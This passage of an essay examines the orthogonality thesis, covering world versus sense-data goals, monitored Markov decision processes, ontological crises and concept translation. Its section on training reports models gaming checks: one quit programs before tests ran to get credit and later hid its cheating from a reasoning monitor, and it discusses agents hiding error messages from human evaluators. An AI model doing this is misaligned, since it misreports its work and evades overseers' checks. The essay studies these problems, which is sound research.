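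The factory beyond the cosmic horizon fits this scheme as another hidden part of the model. This may be a problem because the agent learns its model entirely from inputs, and two models can predict the same inputs but differ on whether the factory still exists after it crosses the horizon. Hibbard's agent gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and a program that deletes things at the horizon needs an extra rule, so the agent will normally favour the model in which the factory survives. Most people would agree with it, but no observation from this side of the horizon could show whether the factory survives.

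Hibbard acknowledges other limits of the approach. The designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and their description may match nothing in it. He thinks they can manage this in the physical world, which they know something about in advance, but not in an environment they know nothing about. (The agent may also change the concepts in its model later, which is a separate problem.) He shows that the method avoids self-delusion in two simple examples but doesn't prove that it does so for a broad class of agents.

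An agent with a world goal also needs its model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A bad model can also kill an agent with a sense-data goal, but that agent can read its current score directly, while an agent with a world goal can be wrong about its score for as long as it exists.

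### Rewards that exist but don't always show

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. A group centred on the University of Alberta has studied what happens without this assumption. Their example is a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the owner still doesn't want water on the floor.

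To describe such cases, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, split the problem in two. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward rᴱ. The monitor is a second process with its own states and actions, such as whether the owner is home and whether the robot calls for attention. It has its own reward rᴹ, which is often a cost. At each step the agent sees both states, but in place of rᴱ it receives whatever the monitor passes on, which may be the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward shown". The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of

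Σ γᵗ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ),

with the true rᴱ in the sum, whether or not the agent saw it. This is a world goal in miniature, because hiding a reward doesn't change how good the action was.

An agent that treats an unobserved reward as zero can do very badly. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees a reward only when it asks to. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10, coming back gives 2, and a round trip between B and C gives a total of 0. The agent can go from B to A without asking to see the reward, ask on the way back, and believe that it gains 2 on every round trip when it actually loses 8.

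This problem differs from the familiar one of sparse rewards, where most actions yield zero reward and the agent has to search for the few that don't. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that the agent can always see a sparse reward, even when it is zero. With a monitor, an agent might get plenty of informative rewards and still have to make an extra effort, such as walking over to press a button, before it can see the one that matters.

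An optimal policy exists in every monitored process, since the monitor affects only what the agent sees. The agent can learn that policy if there are finitely many states and actions, it can keep returning to all of them, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every environment reward has some chance of being shown in some condition of the monitor. The robot can learn about spilled water while the owner is home and apply the lesson when the owner is out, so it doesn't need to see every reward on every occasion.

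### Assuming the worst

If the agent never sees some rewards, many reward functions may fit everything it could observe. The Alberta group calls a process *unsolvable* if no policy is optimal for all of these functions, and *hopeless* if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as when the agent never sees any reward. The vault with the button is hopeless in this sense.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in the unsolvable case an agent can still find the best policy under the assumption that every reward it will never see is as bad as possible. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to some gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The cautious policy is to take the gold, even if going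 left would have led to the treasure.

An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never find out which rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have their algorithm alternate between two kinds of episode. In one kind it goes looking for rewards it hasn't yet seen, and in the other it acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best cautious policy on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows like

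|S|·|A|·H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where |S| and |A| count the states and actions, H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. They also show, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can do essentially better than this dependence on 1/ρ.

The trapdoors that Yang and colleagues used had the same difficulty. An agent that has tried an action a thousand times without seeing its reward can't tell whether the reward is permanently hidden or very rarely shown, unless it knows something about ρ.

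In tests on small grid worlds, the new algorithm beat the best earlier one in 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it in the other five. In one grid with permanently hidden penalties, the earlier algorithm kept incurring them, while the new one learned to avoid them. This test favored pessimism because the hidden squares carried the worst possible reward, and the same policy would have missed a high reward hidden there.

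The theorem guarantees only that an agent following it does as well as it can be *sure* of doing, which may be far short of what the goal allows. In a hopeless process, assuming the worst makes every policy look equally bad with respect to the environment, so the agent can only optimise the penalty for being watched.

### Plants, cacti and trusted models

People rarely treat every unseen case as the worst case. Someone who has watered plants in the living room assumes the plants in the bedroom need water too.

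*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes a simulated robot that could make this kind of inference. The robot watered plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. The process is formally unsolvable because nothing the robot can observe rules out that watering is harmful on the right. But the robot trained a neural network to predict rewards from what it saw in the left half, used the predictions everywhere, and learned to water the plants about equally well on both sides.

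Then they put cacti in the right half, where watering one costs a point. The robot had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, and although cacti looked different to it, it watered them about as often as the plants. The network's average squared error was now more than two billion times as large in the unwatched half as in the watched one. In the earlier room the ratio was almost exactly 1. (The billions mostly reflect how tiny the error was on the watched side, since rewards here only run from −1 to 1.)

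As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to assign similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for strange ones. A cautious policy samples ten models at a time and plans for the most pessimistic. In a garden with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, the ordinary robot watered one of those kinds four times per episode, more than it watered normal plants in the watched half. The cautious robots watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered the normal plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did.

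The robot succeeds in the first room because plants on the right resemble plants on the left, and because the network happens to generalise in the right way. The robot cannot check either fact from its rewards. The sender of the probe also assumes a resemblance, between physics here and physics beyond the horizon, but has much better grounds for doing so. An unobservable goal is tractable to the extent that the agent makes some assumption of this kind and the assumption is true.

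### When the monitor is a person

The guarantees above require a monitor that shows either the true reward or nothing, but human evaluators see part of what a system did, guess the rest, and give a score anyway.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses training on the judgements of such evaluators. In its central argument, the evaluator's average opinion of a policy equals the policy's true value, plus the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, minus the amount by which they underrate it. Training selects the policy that the evaluator rates highest on average. If that policy is truly worse than the best one, the evaluator must overrate it more, or underrate it less, than the best one.

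An agent might hide error messages while it installs software, or waste time on showy proof that it did a good job. It doesn't have to change its own inputs to do either, since it is enough to affect what the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues show that designers can't always fix this by working out exactly what the evaluator could see, because different reward functions may still fit all the feedback.

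### Christiano's worry

Christiano has raised the possibility that world goals are unstable in powerful agents for a related reason. Yudkowsky reports this on Arbital and says he hopes he is quoting Christiano correctly. It may be that only some tractable utility functions can survive in powerful bounded systems that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly ones are not among them. One reason could be that only direct functions of sense data can be "adequately supervised in internal retraining". Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely possibility, but he gives it significant weight.

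A large agent that keeps learning has to keep training its own parts, such as the part that plans routes or the part that recognises wire. Each part needs feedback, which the agent can only compute from data it has. If the target is a camera reading, the agent can compare the part's output with that reading, but if the target is the actual number of paperclips in the universe, it has to use its own estimate, which comes from other parts trained in the same way. A part that learned to inflate the estimate would receive positive feedback, so the agent's own training could create an internal delusion box without any outside interference.

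Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was imagining that superintelligences could optimise only something like internal reinforcement, or that no efficient optimiser with a single goal could be large or improve itself. Christiano answered that both roughly described what he had in mind, and that he couldn't see a meaningful difference between them at the present level of understanding. In the exchange about efficiency, he had also suggested that redirecting such methods toward other goals might be possible but take a lot of resources.

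If the stronger version were true, it would contradict the weak thesis for powerful bounded agents. Such an agent could make paperclips for pay, since it can observe payment, but it couldn't keep paperclips as its final goal. Yudkowsky couldn't avoid the contradiction by calling the goal intractable, because he counts special difficulty in keeping a goal against orthogonality.

There is little evidence on either side. Hibbard's example of the dogs shows that people, who are bounded agents, can care about things they can't currently see, but people are not very powerful by the standards of this debate, and their values drift. The watering robot shows that feedback from watched cases can train a system to do well in unwatched ones, and also that this training can go wrong without the system detecting it. Neither example shows what happens after an agent has retrained itself thousands of times.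 Christiano's worry describes a specific way orthogonality could fail, but nobody has shown that this kind of supervision must fail in every possible design.

### What training tends to produce

AI training today faces a version of the same problem. In a 2025 essay on what he calls "verifier's law", the researcher Jason Wei argued that how easily people can train an AI to do a task depends on how easily they can check the result. A sudoku solution can be checked much faster than it can be found, so a training process can reward millions of correct attempts automatically. An essay on a disputed historical question is much harder to check. Wei's law is a rule of thumb and covers only tasks that are possible.

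Developers have tried to expand what they can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) train models on medical and scientific questions by having another model mark each answer against a checklist. This makes more goals trainable, but the trained model is still rewarded for satisfying the marker, and if the checklist leaves out something important, the marker can miss failures there.

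Models do exploit such gaps. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to get credit for coding tasks by making the program quit before all the tests had run. When the researchers also checked the model's written reasoning and penalised it for openly discussing cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

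Cheating makes it hard even to measure how capable a model is. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes it half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest only because it counts checks passed rather than tasks done. METR doesn't treat any of the three as robust.

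This pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to install a hard-to-check goal by rewarding apparent success, because the system gets the same reward whether it achieved the goal or only seemed to. But the pattern does not establish that these models have sense-data goals. A model that quits a test early may have learned a trick that works on tests, without any general desire for high scores.

That is a problem for value loadability, which concerns what people can build. The weak thesis doesn't depend on any training method, so an agent that really wants paperclips beyond the horizon could be possible even if reward-based training always produced agents that preferred the photograph.

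## Goals stated in concepts the agent may abandon

An agent that wants paperclips beyond the horizon will never see them, but it knows what it means by a paperclip. If it keeps learning, it may lose that concept. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to a quantum ontology, which may contain no atoms, its utility function no longer scores the states it believes in. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

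Any goal about the world may be stated in concepts that the agent later abandons. An agent such as AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its own inputs, which keep the same format whatever it believes about their causes.

### Phlogiston and paperclips

Most chemists of the mid-eighteenth century thought that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. In their view, charcoal left little ash because it was nearly all phlogiston, and a candle in a sealed jar went out once the air could absorb no more. Lavoisier then showed that burning things take oxygen from the air, and within a few decades hardly anyone believed in phlogiston.

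Geraschenko asked whether there could be arbitrarily powerful agents that maximise phlogiston, and why, if the answer differs from the one for paperclips. He also wondered whether a paperclip maximiser might interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases had different answers, and referred to an argument about an AI that considers only universes made of classical atoms.

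The payment test gives different results for paperclips and phlogiston. Someone whom the aliens pay for paperclips gets rich, but someone whom they pay for phlogiston earns nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Phlogiston is therefore an intractable goal in our universe, and the weak thesis doesn't imply that there can be an agent that optimises it. An agent could still have the goal, just as alchemists had the goal of making gold. It might look for phlogiston in places that chemists had overlooked, as a person paid for phlogiston would have to.

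### An AI that believes only in atoms

The argument Yudkowsky had in mind is in *Ontology identification*, an Arbital entry about a machine meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems to have a precise definition, since we can measure it by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine also has unlimited computing power, so the only remaining difficulty is specifying its goal.

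AIXI itself is unsuitable because no general rule can find the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. The entry therefore describes a hypothetical variant, AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulations of universes made of classical atoms. In each simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that are bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. Programmers who knew chemistry but not nuclear physics might think this utility function fully specified the goal.

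When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest hypothesis it has left is that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it has no reason to make the things we call diamonds.

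Letting the agent believe in quantum physics wouldn't help if its utility function stayed the same. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum-mechanical, but assigns zero utility to every quantum world. It can either fill the galaxy with ordinary diamonds, for an expected utility of 0, or do something that would produce one diamond if the classical hypothesis were true, for an expected utility of 0.000001. The agent therefore chooses the second option.

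Yudkowsky doesn't explain how this applies to phlogiston. Presumably a phlogiston maximiser cares only about worlds containing phlogiston, and a paperclip maximiser would behave in much the same way if its goal referred only to some basic paperclip-stuff that doesn't exist. Both agents are possible, and neither would achieve anything in our world. He is right that the cases are alike in that sense, but they differ in how easily someone can restate the goal in modern terms, which affects whether the goal is tractable.

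For diamonds, restating the goal looks like common sense. A carbon atom turns out to be a nucleus with six protons and surrounding electrons, so the agent should count those. *Ontology identification* calls the general task "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it, which slightly understates de Blanc's work.

Even in the easy case, the old definition of carbon doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons and is heavier, and whoever wrote the definition didn't know about neutrons. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it defines programmers as things made of classical carbon atoms, it will have the same trouble locating them.

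This problem can arise without new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered anything new about matter. The entry suggests giving the agent a structural description to look for in its model, such as units made of six things of one kind near six of another, each bound to four similar units in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

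AIXI-atomic is only one bad design, so it doesn't refute the weak thesis. A designer who knew the true physics could define diamond in terms of it, and the agent would never have to abandon the concepts in its goal. Real designers don't know the true physics, so they still face the problem.

### De Blanc's translation method

Colthurst (2013) retells de Blanc's problem as that of a robot that wakes up to find that a new set of states describes the universe better than the one its utility function covers. De Blanc's solution has four steps:

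1. Describe each ontology as a finite list of hidden states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Look for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.
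3. Choose the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible.
4. Give each new state the average score of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r),

where the sum runs over the old states r.

Step 3 does most of the work. To test a pair of maps, start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps should minimise

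Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where x runs over the agent's actions. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes its corridor is four squares long. It can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. To map the new corridor onto the old one, de Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing program ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. This map matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the ends to their old counterparts. It treated the new middle square as about half the old second square and half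 the old third. Under this map the right end scores 1 and every other square scores 0, so the agent should go and stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the ends of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square 0.503. Nothing in the original goal implies that being in the middle is roughly half a success.

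The translation is also inexact. In the new model, a step to the right from the second square leads to the middle square. If the agent predicts this step through the old model, it gives the middle square a probability of only 28% and the square beyond it about 72%. No pair of maps could get every step right, because the old model's four states can't distinguish all five states of the new one. De Blanc observes that translating a state and translating it back nearly recovers the original, but the middle square also comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

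He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different sizes. The hill-climbing also found several local optima, and choosing a different one could have given the agent a different utility function.

Another weakness is that the criterion adds up prediction errors over all the states, whether or not the agent's goal depends on them. A map could therefore do very well overall while badly misplacing the one distinction that matters to the agent.

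### How much of a paperclip?

Suppose an agent treats paperclips as basic objects, then adopts a model that contains only patterns in a field. Two kinds of pattern, A and B, resemble its old paperclips. Both hold sheets of paper together, but A keeps its shape for years, while B dissolves and re-forms several times a second. The agent translates its old concept by counting each A as 0.9 of a paperclip and each B as 0.5. It has enough resources to make either ten As or twenty-five Bs.

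| Weight of B | Score of ten As | Score of twenty-five Bs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 12.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 9 | 7.5 | A |

The choice switches when B's weight is 0.36, and the old goal doesn't determine whether the weight should be above or below that. When people wrote "paperclip" into the utility function, they had no view on how to treat objects that keep dissolving.

No fact would show whether a B is really a paperclip, so the weights only look like probabilities. An agent unsure whether a sealed box contained a paperclip could open the box. Here the agent already knows everything about both patterns and still has to decide how much to value each.

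The agent can easily make both patterns, so search isn't the problem here either. If someone fixes the weights, the goal becomes an ordinary tractable one, and the weak thesis applies to it whichever weights they chose. Without weights, the original goal is incomplete, but it still settles many choices, because ten As beat five Bs with either weight in the table. An agent could make good progress on its old goal by looking for plans that score well under every reasonable translation, and would be stuck only when the translations disagree.

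### Does better physics change the goal?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues from ontological crises against orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to state a utility function is in terms of some ontology, so an agent's intelligence is correlated with its utility function. The concept of a paperclip, for example, seems most relevant around human-level intelligence and less natural far above it. Taylor concludes that this contradicts the strong thesis, and possibly the weak one if some values are incompatible with a realistic ontology.

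Taylor finds translation methods such as de Blanc's unsatisfying. Ideally, the new ontology would only add detail to the old one, but that isn't how physics has developed. She compares the problem to having a plan of a house in mind and then finding that the house has more rooms, connected differently. To line up the two plans, you have to warp one of them. You could measure the warping and pick the plan with the least, but Taylor asks why anyone should trust the measure, which seems to her more like a preference than something rationality can settle. The toy case supports her, because arguing about how to measure warping would mean arguing about whether B's weight is 0.5 or 0.3.

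One commenter replied that the weak thesis still holds, because arbitrarily intelligent agents should be able to reach any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality, along *some* path of learning. This seems right, and it also deals with phlogiston. Nobody could make progress for pay on a goal that fits no realistic ontology, so the tractability condition already excludes such goals.

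Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in humans, objected that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory solution is very weak evidence that none exists, since there might be a generic algorithm that takes an agent from any ontology to any other. Taylor answered that, ideally, a mapping would preserve the old structure exactly, but historical changes in physics don't provide one. They may both be right, since a general method could exist without being the only reasonable one. The weak thesis requires only a translation that some possible agent uses, even if other translations are possible.

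Whether Taylor's argument refutes the strong thesis depends on which agents have to do the translating. Suppose it takes a million lines of code to define a paperclip in terms of quantum fields. A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would need that definition as much as one that wants paperclips for their own sake. The strong thesis allows for difficulties that belong to the goal itself, and the difficulty of defining a paperclip seems to be one of them.

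Taylor also points out that some goals can reuse parts of the agent's own machinery, and this reply doesn't answer that. If an agent thinks by building certain algebraic structures and comparing them with the world, a goal about those structures takes few extra lines to write. The whole program is then shorter than the combined lengths of the intelligence and the goal. This is a problem for her reading of the strong thesis, on which the two lengths should add up, but it doesn't make any paperclip maximiser impossible.

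### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky's principle in these cases is that if X turns out to be made of Y, then by default Y takes over X's role in the utility function. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains this with an imaginary species that wants the world around it to be warm, and not just to feel warm. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some members despair, because heat isn't a basic part of the universe and so, apparently, nothing they care about exists. Yudkowsky advises them to go on valuing heat, understood as that motion.

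He presents this as a claim about how one *should* respond, not a prediction that every agent will. He compares a confused agent, which hasn't decided what to make of the discovery, with two agents that have. One has erased every feeling about warmth, and the other values moving particles as it used to value heat. Both are consistent and neither wants to change, so the confused agent can't choose between them on grounds of consistency. The weak thesis only requires that the agent that still values heat be possible. Someone building a warmth maximiser would have to make sure they built that agent and not the other.

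The rescue is harder when the old concept covers several things. If the species had counted both fireplaces and chilli peppers as "warm", it would have to decide whether to value the chemical in the peppers at all. It is harder still when the old theory was wrong. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had built an explicit moral theory around caloric would be silly to apply it to the nearest thing in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to the motion of particles.

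Phlogiston is much like caloric. A person who wanted phlogiston because they liked fires can go back to liking fires, but an artificial agent with phlogiston as its final goal may have no earlier feeling to go back to, and the nearest modern equivalents lead to different actions. If phlogiston is whatever leaves burning charcoal, it is mostly carbon dioxide, and the agent should burn forests. If it is whatever makes air unable to support a flame, the agent should remove oxygen. If it is what a metal gives up when it rusts, the best candidate might be electrons.

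Arbital raises the general doubt in a related entry on what people would want if they knew all the facts. The entry's one-line introduction is the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has none. The answer depends on why they wanted the juice, and a bare utility function doesn't record the reason.

### Concepts that two models must share

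Some concepts do survive a change of theory, and two mathematical works from 2025 try to explain which. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) investigate when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains the first agent's concepts in some form. Their agents, Alice and Bob, explain their observations with latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin.

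Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions, the second of which they call *mediation*. First, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to some pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. Second, each agent's latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.

Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either observation alone is enough to work it out. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

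The proof has two directions. First, if X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of Alice's latent, then they have that value in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine this value too. Second, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone must determine it, and so must X₂.

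The result also tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, so the second batch almost determines the majority in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (one fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

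Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one. This helps de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the quantum model predicts the same behaviour for the chunks and explains what they have in common, the old temperature is approximately a function of something in that model.

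Even a discarded concept like phlogiston may partly translate into modern terms. Suppose someone takes two samples of air from a sealed jar in which a candle has burned for a while. A chemist who believed in phlogiston would explain what the samples have in common by how much phlogiston the air had absorbed, and a modern chemist would explain it by how much oxygen was left. Either sample is enough to work out the amount of phlogiston, and the samples have little else in common. So if the two chemists predict the same results for these samples, the amount of phlogiston should be a function of the amount of oxygen. But this translation covers only the state of the air in the jar, and doesn't give an agent a substance to maximise.

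Paperclips are a mixed case. The design of a factory's clips is probably close to natural, since any hundred clips reveal it and two batches have little in common beyond it. The number of clips in the universe isn't natural, because one warehouse doesn't reveal how many clips another contains. An agent might get around this by translating "clip of this design" and then counting the clips. The theorem guarantees nothing about objects that only partly fit the design, like pattern B.

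Natural latents also don't always exist. For two observations, an exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observation alone and the two are independent given that quantity. When one does exist, the theorem shows that Bob's model determines its value, but doesn't show how to find it there. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to match words to latents, which is hard.

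Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* approaches the question by looking at how information is stored. According to *Condensation and relevance*, compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate pieces, so that an agent can answer a typical question by looking at only a few of them. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room and each has its own random error. A good condensation stores the room's temperature once, for use with both thermometers, and stores each thermometer's error separately. Someone who asks about the first thermometer then doesn't need to look up the second one's error.

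As *Elementary condensation* explains in plain words, the main conclusion is roughly that any two agents who organise the data well enough will agree on its concepts. This assumes that both start from the same basic variables, such as instrument readings, and meet further conditions on how well they have organised them. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* describes a favourable case in which one or a few observations are enough to estimate the relevant latents precisely. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, and Demski, who reviewed the theory in *Condensation*, also sees a resemblance between the two projects.

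Both theories make it more plausible that an agent could carry some goals through a change of ontology. They apply best to goals about things that leave many separate traces in the world, such as temperature and common manufactured objects. They apply less well to goals that depend on something that leaves few traces, such as whether a particular person once owned this paperclip. Both theories concern what agents can predict, so neither can determine how much value pattern B should have.

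### The price of translation

An April 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible but argues that it would probably lose to its competitors. The maximiser has to keep the concept of a paperclip coherent through every change in its understanding of physics, go on valuing paperclips after it learns that the goal was an accident of training, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals pursue intelligence and power directly, so they don't need what the essay calls a "translation layer". According to the essay, the maximiser's disadvantage would probably decide the contest if the competition were harsh enough.

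No one knows how large this disadvantage would be. Defining "paperclip" in the latest physics might take a fixed amount of resources, which a large agent would hardly notice. The rivals may also have to work to define their own goal. A critic of the essay pointed out that there are endless ways of having more intelligence, including ever more mathematics of different kinds. An agent that wants "more intelligence" therefore has to decide which kinds count, and may have to decide again after each change in its ontology.

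Another critic replied that even the strong thesis doesn't cover which goals win in competition. He takes it to mean that someone who deeply understood intelligence, in a universe without rival agents, could build a mind to pursue almost any goal without much extra difficulty. He thinks it is trivially true that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. The reply is clearly right about the weak thesis, which the essay doesn't dispute. But the essay is relevant to predictions about AI, and its author names evidence that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

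*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) goes further and suggests that people survive changes of world view because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person has slightly different values when drinking coffee in the morning and when walking around campus that evening, and a new idea can pass through all these versions of the person until some of them adapt. If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, then any mind capable of revolutionary science must let its values drift, and a paperclip maximiser could not both make radical discoveries and keep the goal of maximising paperclips.

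This would threaten the weak thesis for highly intelligent agents, but it depends on a condition that the essay supports only with the example of humans. De Blanc's agent used a fixed rule to translate its goal, and the goal did not drift, but the crisis it faced was only the addition of one square to a corridor. Nobody has shown whether such a rule can work for the whole of physics.

### Before or after the agent learns

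Whether a goal counts as tractable can depend on when someone asks. If the aliens had offered a chemist money for phlogiston in 1750, the chemist would have answered both of Yudkowsky's questions with confidence, planning to burn a lot of charcoal and expecting a high yield. The chemist would have judged the goal tractable, but the aliens would never have paid, because phlogiston does not exist.

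Learning can also show that a seemingly hopeless goal is achievable. The alchemist could not turn lead into gold with a furnace or any other method he knew, but physicists have since done it in particle accelerators, in tiny amounts.

Yudkowsky describes his two questions as factual, and he allows the person who answers them to be superintelligent. Both points suggest that the search for good actions should be judged by the best understanding the agent could reach, not by its starting beliefs. Otherwise, maximising phlogiston would count as tractable for an agent with a sufficiently bad theory of fire, and the weak thesis would imply that such an agent could succeed, even though phlogiston does not exist.

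The alchemist couldn't have defined gold as atoms with 79 protons, but he could have pointed to a ring and asked for more of whatever it was made of. Physicists would then have known what to aim for, though not whether he would accept radioactive gold. De Blanc likewise suggests choosing the translation method and applying it to every ontology in some large family before anyone switches the agent on.

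If the agent instead chose its translation after learning, with no prior rule to constrain it, it could count whatever it found easiest to make as a paperclip. The tractability condition would then exclude no goal, not even one about phlogiston. So the standard for success has to come from the original goal, even though the agent may need much better physics to apply it.

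## Goals about how the agent thinks

Diamonds, phlogiston and paperclips are all supposed to be things outside the agent. An agent can also have goals about itself, such as being stupid, never telling a lie, or letting people correct it. Two restrictions in the Arbital entry determine how the weak thesis treats such goals.

"Tractable" covers only the search for external actions, so any special difficulty in continuing to pursue U, or in designing a successor that would pursue it, counts against orthogonality. The thesis also excludes goals that "require cognitive algorithms and not just results", such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

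### How the thesis could turn out false

Some opponents of orthogonality predict roughly that every paperclip maker above a certain level of intelligence would think about its goal, find it silly and take up kindness instead. If "tractable" included staying committed to a goal, a defender could reply that making paperclips had been intractable all along, and no discovery about minds could count against the thesis. The first restriction rules out this reply. If these opponents were right, wire would still be easy to buy and bend, so the goal would be tractable and the thesis would be false for agents above that level.

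Besides the story of Gandhi and the pill, Yudkowsky's evidence that this won't happen comes from work on "tiling" agents, which are mathematical descriptions of agents that can reason about their own successors and keep their preferences stable. Arbital reports that all the designs so far allow any utility function. As of early 2017, the latest needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions it considered. Taken literally, a proposition of size 10 would need 2^(2^10) steps, or about 10^308. Yudkowsky says that an opponent must now claim that researchers can make such designs efficient for kind goals but not for making paperclips. Nobody has shown that, but designs this slow are also weak evidence about agents that could exist.

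### An agent that wants to be stupid

Armstrong excludes the goal "I want to be an idiot!", along with indirect versions such as wanting to impress people who want you to be an idiot. He has to exclude them because his thesis pairs goals with high intelligence, and an agent with one of these goals wouldn't stay highly intelligent.

The weak thesis arguably doesn't need to exclude goals about how the agent thinks. A machine's intelligence is a fact about the world, and someone who was offered a fortune to make the machine stupid could delete half its memory. A machine that wanted to be stupid for its own sake could do the same to itself. It couldn't pursue the goal any further afterwards, but that would also be true of a machine that had done it for money.

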